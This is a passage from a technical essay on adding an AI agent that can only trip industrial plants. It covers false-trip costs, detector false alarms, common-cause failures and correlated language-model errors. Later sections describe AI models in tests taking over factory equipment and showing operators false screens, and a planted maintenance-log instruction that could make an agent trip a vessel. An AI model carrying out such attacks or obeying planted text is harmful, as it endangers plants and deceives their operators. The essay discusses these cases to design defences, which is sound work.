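| A trip costs $100,000 | 3 | 9 |
| Chance of an accident at a restart is 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

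The agent is most useful where the existing protection is weak. On a plant whose PFD is already 0.001, its benefit would justify only one false trip in 23 years. Cheaper actions also allow more mistakes. If the agent cut the feed instead of tripping the plant, which would cost $20,000 each time and require no restart, it could be wrong 22 times a year, as long as the cut was enough to prevent the accident.

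These costs don't include lost trust. The agent reduces the chance of missing a demand from 0.01 to 0.001. If frustrated operators bypassed the whole shutdown function for an extra 3.3 days a year, the chance would return to 0.01, cancelling the agent's safety benefit. The agent should therefore have its own bypass, so that operators who distrust it can switch it off without disabling the original protection.

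Operators would find it hard to keep trusting the agent even if it met its target. At 0.43 false trips a year, it would prevent one accident about every 1,100 years and make about 476 false trips for each one prevented. If it also noticed 90% of the demands that the SIS handles anyway, operators would see about one correct warning every 11 years, and four or five needless trips in the same period.

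### Seven false alarms a day

Published detectors are far from this target, although their scores can look nearly perfect. *A Robust Hybrid Framework Combining Deductive Temporal Logic and Machine Learning* (Mehrpouyan, 2025) combined written rules with learned classifiers to find faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant described earlier. The detector reached an F1 score of about 0.99 on process faults and raised "only seven false alarms over 24h".

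The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of real faults that the detector finds. With precision P and recall R, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so a perfect detector scores 1.

Seven false alarms a day is about 2,600 a year. That is roughly 6,000 times the break-even rate and 280 times the rate above which restarts would cause more accidents than the agent prevents. If every alarm shut the plant down, it would hardly run.

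A detector with a high F1 score can still raise many false alarms, because the score depends on how common faults are in the test data. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a plant-fault dataset in which 30% of the examples are anomalies. Suppose a detector flags 99% of the faulty readings in such a dataset and wrongly flags 0.24% of the normal ones. Its precision, recall and F1 score are all about 0.99. But on a healthy plant that takes a reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, the same detector raises about seven false alarms a day.

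If that plant has one real demand in ten years, the detector will raise about 25,000 false alarms in that time, even though it tells faulty readings from normal ones as well as it did in the test.

Leaves and other debris from rivers sometimes clog the cooling-water filters at Blayais, a French nuclear site with four reactors. Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026), in *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, tested 29 detectors on 25 years of hourly data from the site, during which clogging triggered 20 reactor shutdowns. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those 223,000 hours would raise about 220 false alarms. Because the shutdowns were so rare, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false even if it also caught all 20 events.

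Many of the 29 detectors made the same mistakes. Two of their shared false alarms coincided with planned shutdowns of one reactor, which were unusual but harmless. The cause of a third, in March 2007, is less clear. High river flow and a very large tide had made clogging likely, and staff may have prevented a shutdown by intervening. The French utility EDF, whose researchers took part in the study, has not put any of the detectors into service.

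Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, converted error rates into workload. For a detector that decides every 30 seconds, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three. To stay below 0.43 a year, the rate would have to be about one in 2.5 million. (Successive errors often belong to one long false alarm, so the number of separate trips would be lower than these figures suggest.)

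Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, tested 11 detectors against simulated cyberattacks, allowing them a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The data came from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. When an attack made sensors drift, the better of two neural-network detectors flagged every altered reading in the simulator's data but only 10% in the real facility's. Older statistical methods did much better there, flagging every altered reading in seven of nine kinds of attack. An ordinary limit alarm, which resembles the vessel's 50-bar trip, raised no false alarms but missed nearly all the milder attacks.

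### From an alarm to a trip

An alarm takes an operator a few minutes to handle, so a company can accept far more alarms than trips. Getting from seven false alarms a day to 0.43 false trips a year requires a further step that rejects all but one in 6,000 of the false alarms and still lets the real ones through.

One simple way to reduce needless shutdowns is to wait for several alarms in a row. A detector that wrongly flags one reading in 400 raises about seven false alarms a day. If its errors were independent, three in a row would happen once in 400³ = 64 million readings, or about once in 61 years. But errors tend to persist. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), which describes a monitoring system in use at electricity plants, reports that most of the system's false positives came from conditions unlike its training data. Such conditions can last for hours, and a third alarm during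 that time adds little evidence to the first.

The same system ranks its alarms, and experts review the most serious ones in a daily report. Before this, the operators' main problem had been the number of alarms. Ranking works for slow deterioration, but a daily report comes too late if a vessel could rupture within the hour.

An agent can also gather more evidence before it acts. Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act*, gives the example of a group of sensor readings that have stopped changing. Either the network link has failed or the module that digitises the readings has frozen. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour. If the staff choose the wrong repair, the plant keeps running on old readings and drifts towards a trip. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which of the two has failed.

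To find out when such checks are worthwhile, Ruzbahani simulated 1,990 faults and disturbances on the Tennessee Eastman process. At 9,908 points during these incidents, he ran the simulation forward with each available action and compared the costs. When he scored the actions using the true cause, checking was best in only about 1% of all decisions, because a check adds little when the cause is already known. He then scored the decisions in which the link and the module were both plausible causes, weighting each cause by its probability. Checking was best in 15.5% of these decisions, and in 33.1% of such decisions in a harder set of cases with no backup channel.

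These decisions concerned repairs rather than trips, but an agent guarding the vessel has a similar choice. In the slow pressure rise described earlier, the vessel takes 34 minutes to go from 43 bar to a possible rupture, so a two-minute check uses little of the available time. In the fast rise it takes 85 seconds, so the agent has to act on what it already knows. Ruzbahani's result also suggests that an agent trained on past accidents whose causes are known might learn to act at once, because checking would never appear to help.

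### How often existing protection trips

Nuclear reactors and power lines give some idea of what real protection systems achieve, although neither record counts needless trips alone.

NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a page on a trade website, lists 779 scrams (emergency shutdowns) at US reactors since 2011. Automatic systems started 464 of them and operators started the other 315. The United States had 95 operating reactors in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so a typical reactor has about one scram every two years. Many of these scrams were justified, so needless ones must be less frequent. An agent that met the 0.43 target could still nearly double the number of times a reactor shuts down.

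Over the past five years, reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that produced nothing for 11 days would lose 264,000 megawatt-hours, worth about $10 million at an assumed $40 each. At that cost per trip, with the other figures unchanged, the agent could cause only about 0.04 false trips a year before their cost exceeded its benefit. The cost of a false trip is probably lower, because reactors regain power gradually and the 11-day average includes time spent repairing real faults.

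Relays on the power grid trip much more often. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and its *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 19,370 protection operations and 1,085 misoperations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. A misoperation can be an unnecessary trip, a slow trip or a failure to trip. WECC oversees reliability in the western grid, and its *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) gives a rate of 4.3% there for the last quarter of 2025. Only six of the 53 misoperations were slow trips or failures to trip during a fault, so most of the others were probably unnecessary trips. WECC considers those six more serious than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system for longer.

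Relays have a better ratio of correct to false trips than the agent could realistically achieve, partly because lightning and falling trees cause many real faults for them to clear. They also err less often. North America has about 30,000 high-voltage circuits, so there was roughly one misoperation a year for every 28 circuits. An agent that made 0.43 false trips a year would err about 12 times as often as the protection on an average circuit.

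Engineers can usually find out why a relay tripped. In the western grid, the leading cause was incorrect settings (17 cases), which engineers can correct once they find them. ReliabilityFirst, the body responsible for another part of the grid, is most concerned in its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) about misoperations that nobody can explain, because they are likely to happen again. An agent's false trips might often be unexplained, since a learned model has no single setting to inspect. ReliabilityFirst also warns that operators who hurry to restore power without a proper diagnosis can cause repeat misoperations. Similarly, if an agent tripped a plant because of a badly calibrated sensor, a quick restart would probably lead to another trip.

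### Penalties that teach an agent to trip too readily

How often an agent trips the plant depends partly on the penalties developers set in training. As with the vessel's earlier 0.2% threshold, an agent that minimises its expected penalty will trip whenever the chance of an accident exceeds C / A, where C is the penalty for a trip and A is the penalty for an accident. If the penalties match the true costs in the example, the threshold is $1.05 million / $500 million, or 0.21%. If developers set the trip penalty at only $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%, about a tenth of the justified level. If they penalise accidents but not downtime, C is zero and the agent will trip at any risk. Because a running plant always carries some risk, the agent would learn to keep it shut down.

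Many experiments on simulated plants have the opposite bias, against shutting down. Ruzbahani penalizes trips and lost production as well as running close to the limits, and Alhazmi, in the language-model tests described earlier, counted an orderly shutdown as a failure. This makes sense for an agent whose job is to keep the plant running. A trip-only agent needs realistic penalties for both accidents and trips, or it will learn to trip too often or too rarely.

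An agent trained with the correct penalties can still trip the plant needlessly if its training data exaggerates how common danger is. Developers often give rare faults extra weight so that a model doesn't ignore them, as Mehrpouyan did with a "class-balanced" classifier. Suppose an agent trains on equal numbers of dangerous and normal cases and then reports a 99% chance of danger, which is odds of 99 to 1. If only one case in a million is dangerous on the real plant, the correct odds are about 99 to a million, or 0.01%. That is well below the 0.21% threshold for a trip, but an agent that trusted its own 99% would trip the plant anyway. Developers can correct for this if they have a good estimate of the real base rate.

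A needless trip is also hard to identify in a live plant. After the agent closes the valve, no accident happens, whether or not one was coming, so the agent or its supplier can count even a needless trip as a success. If later training rewards the agent for every trip not followed by an accident, the agent will learn to trip more often. Engineers therefore have to investigate each trip and penalize the agent for those with no real cause.

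The people who set the threshold may face the same incentives. A supplier that could be liable for a missed accident but doesn't pay for downtime has a reason to make its agent cautious. A plant manager whose bonus depends on production has a reason to raise the threshold or switch the agent off. A contract could make the supplier pay part of the cost of each false trip.

### Seven plant-years without a false trip

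In shadow running, the agent's trip calls are recorded but not carried out. The plant keeps running after each call, so engineers can usually see whether the danger was real, which an actual shutdown can hide.

Lundteigen and Rausand treat spurious trips as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate. If that rate is r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.43, a company needs this chance to be at most 5% when r = 0.43:

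e^(−0.43t) = 0.05, so t ≈ 7 years

If the agent makes a false call during the trial, the company has to run it for longer:

| False trip calls in the trial | Plant-years needed to support 0.43 a year | Plant-years needed to support 9 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 0.7 |

If the other figures in the example are right, four months without a false call is therefore enough to show that restarts won't cause more accidents than the agent prevents, but it takes much longer to show that the agent pays for itself.

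Similar arithmetic applies to other kinds of detector. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates that cameras inspecting products need at least 299 normal samples to support a 1% false-positive rate with 95% confidence. With 150 samples, the lowest rate they can support is 1.98%.

A good agent may still fail a seven-year trial that allows no false trips. If its true rate is 0.2 false trips a year, less than half the limit, it has only about a 25% chance of going seven years without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to average no more than one false trip in 66 years. The company should therefore decide before the trial how many false trips to allow, and accept that allowing any requires a longer trial.

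Seven similar plants could supply the seven years of operation in one year, and recordings could supply them in days. Companies have few records of real emergencies but many years of records of ordinary operation, so a company could replay seven years of data that the agent had not seen in training and count how often it called for a shutdown. An agent's false-trip rate is therefore much easier to establish than its ability to catch dangers that the SIS misses, which could take thousands of years of operation to show.

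The recordings have to cover the conditions in which the agent will work. In Blakely's data from the sodium facility, 96% of the segments were steady operation and none were start-ups or shutdowns. An agent could pass a test on such data and then trip the plant at every start-up. False calls may also come in clusters, for instance if the agent misinterprets a new sensor's readings for a week. The Poisson formula assumes they don't, so seven years of data from a plant where little changed would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

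Engineers will sometimes disagree about whether an alarm was false. The March 2007 alarm at Blayais would count against a detector if the reactors had never been in danger, but in its favour if staff had prevented a shutdown by clearing the filters. The company should have people who don't work for the supplier make these judgements.

Updating the model restarts the trial, because the evidence applies only to the version that produced it. A company that replaces its model every year could never complete seven years of live shadow running on one plant. It could replay the old recordings with each new version, but once developers have used the results to correct the model, those recordings are in effect training data and the company needs new ones.

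## Whether the AI's trip is independent of the control system and of attackers

The break-even rate of 0.43 false trips a year depends on the AI agent catching 90% of the demands that the safety instrumented system (SIS) misses. That is plausible only if whatever disables the SIS leaves the agent working. If a frozen transmitter gives both a false reading, the agent will miss those demands too, however well it did in tests with good data. Similarly, an intruder who can alter the plant's data can mislead the agent and the operators at the same time.

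### What IEC 61511 requires

The process industry's IEC standard does not require complete independence. Its first edition requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that it can't compromise the safety instrumented system (SIS), but allows the two to exchange information. They may even share a device whose failure would require the SIS to act, if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

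Designers must also check whether one cause could disable several layers of protection. They have to consider how independent and different the layers are, and how far apart the equipment stands. In IEC's example, material that plugs a relief valve may also plug the SIS's sensors.

The standard limits how much a company can rely on protection outside the SIS. The first edition requires the risk reduction claimed for a control system to be below ten. The second, as Ed Marszal explains in the Kenexis podcast, allows exactly ten, which corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. An agent outside the SIS would presumably face the same limit. Even if it caught 99 dangers in 100, the company could claim only nine in ten in its safety calculation, and would still need evidence for that.

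The second edition also limits how many times a company can count the control system in one accident scenario. IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a technical report on the changes, explains that the new edition had to address a trend of sharing automation systems among safety functions. Marszal summarises the limit as two per scenario. If a control fault starts the scenario, it counts as one of the two, so the company can count only one protective layer that runs through the control system. If something else starts it, the company can count two such layers.

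The vessel's 45-bar alarm already runs through the control system, and an agent that gets its readings from there would also depend on that system. If a control fault caused the pressure rise, the company could therefore count either the alarm or the agent as a layer of protection, but not both.

Marszal adds that two layers should share only the control system's processor, with separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices. He calculates that two such layers can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000.

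He also warns against treating a backup controller as an independent one, because the backup takes over only if the system detects a fault in the main controller. A second server running the same agent would have the same weakness. It would help if the first server crashed, but not if the agent kept running and gave the wrong answer.

### The beta factor

The calculation of spurious trips used the beta factor, β, which is the share of failures that affect every channel at once. It applies to dangerous failures as well as to false readings. If a transmitter fails at a rate λ, it fails alone at a rate (1 − β)λ and together with its counterparts at a rate βλ.

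Suppose the vessel has two SIS transmitters and either can trip it. With the earlier fault rate λ (one hidden fault per million hours) and yearly tests (interval τ), the chance that neither works when needed is about

βλτ/2 + [(1 − β)λτ]²/3

With β = 0, this is 0.000026, or one demand in 39,000. With β = 15%, it rises to 0.00068, or about one in 1,500, and nearly all of that comes from the first term. When two components share some causes of failure, making each a little more reliable in other respects hardly helps.

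*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimated β by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and discussing the failures with operating staff. Its values are two to four times those in a 2013 reliability handbook.

| Equipment | β from the field study | β in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 12% | 5% |
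| Pressure relief valves | 11% | 5% |
| Process transmitters | 15% | 6% |
| Gas detectors | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 15% | 7% |
| Fire dampers | 20% | 5% |

*Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* (2016), a journal article on the same data, confirms that the new values are higher than those in many other sources. The values are averages, and some installations had no common-cause failures in a given group of equipment while others had far more than the average. A company should therefore adjust β for its own plant, and Hauge and colleagues provide checklists for this.

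These figures describe similar components at the same site, such as two pressure transmitters. They apply to the sensors and valves the agent depends on, but they don't give a β for an AI agent and an SIS, which fail in different ways.

### How a shared sensor reduces the benefit

Suppose a safety function has a PFD of 0.01, and the company adds an agent that misses one demand in ten. The agent has its own circuit and its own shutdown valve. If the agent and the function fail independently, the chance that both miss a demand is

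0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

which is a tenfold improvement. Now suppose that half of the function's failures come from a pressure transmitter that the agent also relies on. When that transmitter fails, the agent misses the danger too. The agent can help only with the other half:

0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0055

The improvement is now less than twofold. A better model would make little difference, because the PFD would still be 0.005 even if the agent never made a mistake of its own.

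Giving the agent its own transmitter and valve would restore much of the benefit, but not all if they were the same types as the originals. Suppose the function's valve causes the other half of its failures. With β at 15% for the transmitters and 12% for the valves, the shared failures contribute 0.15 × 0.005 + 0.12 × 0.005 = 0.00135. The agent misses a tenth of the remaining 0.00865, which brings the total to about 0.0022.

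| What the agent shares with the safety function | PFD of both together | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 | 10 times |
| Nothing, but its transmitter and valve are the same types | 0.0022 | 4.5 times |
| The transmitter | 0.0055 | 1.8 times |
| The transmitter and the valve | 0.01 | None |

Sharing a sensor also halves the break-even rate of false trips, from 0.43 to 0.21 a year in the earlier example.

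The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can tell that the transmitter is wrong. An agent that also reads the flows might notice that more gas is entering the vessel than leaving while the pressure reading stays at 39 bar. If it noticed 60% of the transmitter's failures this way, the PFD would be 0.4 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0025, almost as low as with a separate transmitter of the same type. But the company would have to demonstrate the 60% by feeding the agent false readings, because ordinary test data wouldn't show it.

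### What an agent could share with the plant

Sensors are only one of several things an agent and a plant may have in common.

| Shared item | What could go wrong on the vessel | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The pressure transmitter freezes at 39 bar | It misses the danger unless other readings reveal the fault |
| Network | A failed switch stops the flow of data | It can't see the vessel |
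| Power | The computer room loses its supply | It stops, although gas may still be flowing |
| Software supplier | One faulty update reaches the controllers and the agent's server | It may fail just as the controllers cause an upset |
| Maintenance staff | A technician makes the same calibration error on two transmitters | Its separate transmitter is wrong too |
| Model | A copy of the agent runs the process | It may repeat the copy's mistake |
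| Shutdown valve | The valve sticks open | Its trip call does nothing |

The network and power failures are the easiest to manage because operators can easily detect them. The agent's server can send a signal every few seconds, and an alarm can sound if the signal stops. Operators then know that the vessel has only its original protection. A miscalibrated transmitter or a mistaken model would not stop the signal, so this alarm would not alert operators to either problem.

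The 61508 Association notes that control and safety systems from different companies usually have different design teams, which gives some assurance against common flaws. A supplier that provides both has to build in the differences deliberately. The association recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures for the two systems, because the same person might otherwise design or modify both. A company could apply this advice to an agent by having one team maintain the SIS and another maintain the agent.

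### Language models that make the same mistakes

If one AI agent runs the vessel and another guards it, the safety calculation depends on how often they make the same mistake. There is no field data on this comparable to the figures for valves and transmitters, but several studies of language models answering questions suggest that different models often fail together.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

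Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A plant that chose the two most accurate models might therefore get less independence than it expected.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models tend to fail on the same questions, on a scale where 0 means that two models' errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. Copies of the same model averaged 0.68, and pairs of different models averaged 0.40. If this correlation is ρ, a group of N forecasters is equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies of the same model are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies could never raise that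 above 1.5.

The same numbers show what a second agent might add. If each agent misses a share p of dangers, both miss the same one with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For agents that each miss one danger in ten:

| Second agent | ρ | Share of dangers that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1% |
| A different model | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Another copy of the same model | 0.68 | 7.1% |

These are rough guides because Begin and colleagues used small open models and questions designed around common human misconceptions, which may make the correlation higher than it would be on plant data.

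The correlation seems high for larger models too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves, since two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had copied the other's reasoning.

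*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them. Whether their agreement is excessive therefore depends on whether the comparison accounts for question difficulty. This matters for explaining why models fail together, but it matters less for a safety calculation, because if two agents both miss a corroded vessel, the gas escapes whether the cause was similar training or faint evidence.

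A conventional detector may be a better partner for a language model than a second language model, because its errors may be more independent. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, the study in which language models often rejected a specialist program's correct answers, the language models were wrong in about 35% of cases and the specialist in about 17%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in 5.9% of cases. Both were actually wrong in at most 7.2%, which implies a correlation of less than 0.1. This comparison is rough and comes from one simulated plant and one specialist program.

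### An agent that would judge its own mistakes

The case for AI control relied on a separate SIS to catch the controller's mistakes. An agent that both operated the vessel and decided when to trip it could not provide this check. Suppose the agent wrongly infers from a noisy flow reading that the outlet is open, so it opens the inlet further to keep the pressure at 40 bar. When the pressure rises, the agent predicts from the same false inference that the gas will soon escape through the outlet, so it doesn't call for a trip.

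This is the same problem as the shared transmitter, except that control and shutdown share an inference instead. The agent's mistake creates the need for a shutdown and also keeps the agent from triggering one. The agent may catch nine in ten dangers in a general test, but it is most likely to misjudge the ones it creates.

Giving the two jobs to separate copies of one model might not help much. Suppose each copy misjudges one situation in ten and their errors have a correlation of 0.68. When the operating copy makes a mistake, the protecting copy will make it too about 71% of the time. The protecting copy would therefore reduce the resulting accidents by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 10 for an independent agent and about 2.2 for a different model with a correlation of 0.40.

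Kim and colleagues observed a similar effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the grader. An agent reviewing another agent's settings on the vessel could likewise approve a bad setting because it would have chosen the same one.

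The vessel's 50-bar trip doesn't depend on either agent's reasoning, so it would still catch most of these mistakes. A company that lets AI operate the plant should therefore give little or no credit to a protective agent built on the same model.

### Triton and the safety controllers

Common-cause calculations cover accidental failures, but an attacker can deliberately disable several layers of protection, choose when to do it, and create the dangerous condition. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.1 does not measure this risk, because the same person may be able to defeat both the safety function and the agent.

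In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Hart Energy reports that a US indictment accuses an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute of conspiring to hack the refinery between May and September that year. The indictment says the conspirators installed Triton malware on a Schneider Electric safety system. It does not name the refinery, but earlier reports identified it as Petro Rabigh.

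The tampering tripped the plant, apparently by accident. The trip was costly but comparatively safe, because someone who can alter safety controllers may also be able to stop them from responding to a real danger. The plant could then have kept running without protection, and nobody would have known until a danger arose or someone tested the controllers.

Supporters of a protective agent can cite Triton. If an attacker disabled the vessel's safety controllers, an agent could still close the shutdown valve, as long as it had its own sensors and a connection to the valve that didn't run through those controllers. However, an agent on the same network as the controllers could give an intruder another way in.

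### AI agents that attack industrial networks

Attacks like this used to require rare expertise, which AI may now partly supply. In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported tests of leading AI models in an isolated laboratory that imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. The models met all eight of the company's attack objectives, according to *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026). In the last test, they took control of the arm and moved it.

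In one run, a model went from breaching the outer edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives the same figure. The models had no engineering documents. Pogorelec notes that they mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but that the work used to take several specialists and days of effort. The test rules required a person to approve any physical action.

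Two of the results bear directly on independence. One model found that it could send commands to the controllers while showing the operators false information, so the operators could not have relied on the control room's screens to check what the plant was doing. Another model recognised a protective relay as important to safety and identified a possible way to take control of it. Security measures slowed the models, and a setting on one piece of equipment blocked a remote command to start a motor, but the models often found another route.

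The laboratory represented a factory, so the tests don't show how well a refinery's separate SIS would withstand the same models. Axios' *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026) describes other tests, in which results varied widely among ten unnamed models. Frenos, the security company that ran them, found that three models produced successful attack plans in about 90% of attempts, while three others that the researchers also considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 18 to 32%. The models only planned attacks, but Axios points out that even a failed attack can disrupt industrial equipment, which may react badly to unexpected commands.

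Pogorelec reports that in the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a gas-turbine plant in Britain for four days.

### How a trip permission could become a means of sabotage

An attacker who wants to stop a plant may find it easier to deceive an agent than to break into the SIS, because the agent reads many more sources. If the attacker can alter enough of them to make a safe vessel look as if it is about to rupture, the agent, working as designed, will close the inlet.

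An agent built on a language model may also follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. Suppose the agent checks the maintenance log for recent repairs. An attacker who can add an entry could include an instruction to trip the vessel. The agent might treat this as an order, even though a person would see only an odd comment. A narrow model that reads only numbers isn't vulnerable to planted instructions, although false readings can still mislead it.

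For equipment that is safe to stop, trip-only permission limits the harm an attacker can do through the agent to lost production. If the attacker's false data indicates danger, the agent stops the vessel. If the data indicates normal conditions, the agent does nothing, and the vessel still has its 50-bar trip. With operating permission, the agent could instead be deceived into raising the pressure, which would create a real demand on the trip and a possible explosion.

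That loss can still be serious. An attacker can cause a false trip each time the plant restarts, or stop every plant that uses the same agent during a cold week when people need the gas. In the earlier example, restarts cause more accidents than the agent prevents once there are nine false trips a year, and a determined attacker could cause nine in a few weeks. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as with an aircraft or a loaded power grid, an attacker could do harm just by triggering the trip.

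Shadow running gives little protection against attackers. Seven plant-years without a false trip can show that an agent rarely makes a mistake by accident, but not how it responds to someone trying to cause one. The company would need separate tests in which security specialists try to deceive the agent.

### Separate sensors and a separate valve

Giving the agent its own transmitter is probably the most valuable remedy for accidental failures. In the worked example, it removes most of the failures that the agent shares with the safety function. If the transmitter's signal reaches the agent without passing through the control system, it also makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to falsify two sets of readings and make them agree.

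The costs are the transmitter, its wiring and its yearly tests. A second device of the same type can fail for the same reason as the first, as the 15% figure for transmitters indicates. Marszal notes that even separate connections to a pipe can plug at the same time, because the same material flows past both. The agent could avoid some of these shared failures by estimating the pressure from flow and temperature, or by using a gauge that works on another principle, but these methods may be less accurate.

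A second shutdown valve costs more because it requires work on the pipe itself, and it adds another part that can close by mistake. Without it, the agent can't help when the original valve sticks. A company that already plans to fit a second valve could get a better return by connecting both valves to the SIS as well as to the agent.

### One-way data and one wire back

An agent needs a lot of data from the plant but has to send back only one message, so engineers can use a separate connection for each direction. Plant data can reach the agent through a one-way link, often called a data diode. It has a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the agent's end, so no signal can travel back through it. The agent can send its trip call on a dedicated wire that carries only "trip" or "no trip".

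With this arrangement, an intruder who takes over the agent's server can stop the vessel but can't move the control valve, change the trip setting or reset a trip. The restriction is physical, so it doesn't depend on passwords or the agent's behaviour.

The wire could lead to the SIS logic or directly to the circuit that holds the shutdown valve open. A direct wire could join the circuit of the manual pushbutton, which bypasses the SIS logic. The agent could then still close the valve if the safety controllers had failed or an attacker had altered them. But the circuit would need its own latch, and a fault in the new connection could disable the pushbutton. The company would have to design and test the connection to the same standard as the rest of the safety function.

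One-way data flow has other drawbacks. The agent can't request an extra measurement before it acts, so a person would have to make the two-minute checks that help avoid false trips. Technicians would need to install updates at the server instead of sending them through the plant network. The link also doesn't stop false data that starts on the plant's side from reaching the agent.

Removing text from the agent's inputs would protect it from planted instructions, but it would also take away the maintenance log, which might be the agent's only evidence of a corroded wall. As a compromise, a person could enter a few checked facts from the log as numbers, such as the measured thickness of the steel, though the agent would miss anything that person left out.

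### A different model or a different kind of check

If AI also operates the plant, using a different company's model for protection is better than using a second copy of the same model. The figures for question answering suggest that this would reduce the share of dangers both models miss from about 7% to 5%. However, the plant's operator would have to test two models, run separate trials for each and monitor updates from two suppliers.

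Cheaper methods can provide some of the same benefit. Begin and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. A conventional program that compares the flows in and out might do better, because it shares neither training data nor methods with a language model. If the program's errors had a correlation of 0.08 with the agent's and each missed one danger in ten, fewer than 2% of dangers would get past both.

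To reduce false trips, the company might already want a conventional check that must confirm the agent's call. If that check has its own sensors, it can also guard against sabotage, because an attacker would have to fool both the agent and the check.

### A limit on repeated trips

A simple limit would let the agent trip the vessel once and then disconnect the agent's input until an engineer has investigated. The limit must work outside the agent, in a relay or a short fixed program, so that an intruder who controls the agent can't remove it. An attacker would then get one shutdown per investigation, however often they repeated the false data. The earlier limit on how many vessels agents may close at once would also restrict an attacker.

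The main drawback is that the agent might be disconnected when it is needed. If staff restarted the vessel before finishing the investigation, the vessel would go through a risky start-up without the agent. The company could avoid this by requiring an engineer to reconnect the agent before any restart. That would lengthen the shutdown, and managers under pressure to resume production might cut the investigation short.

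An attacker could also use the limit to remove the agent by causing one false trip and waiting for staff to restart without it. The limit should therefore apply only to the agent, so the vessel always keeps its original protection.
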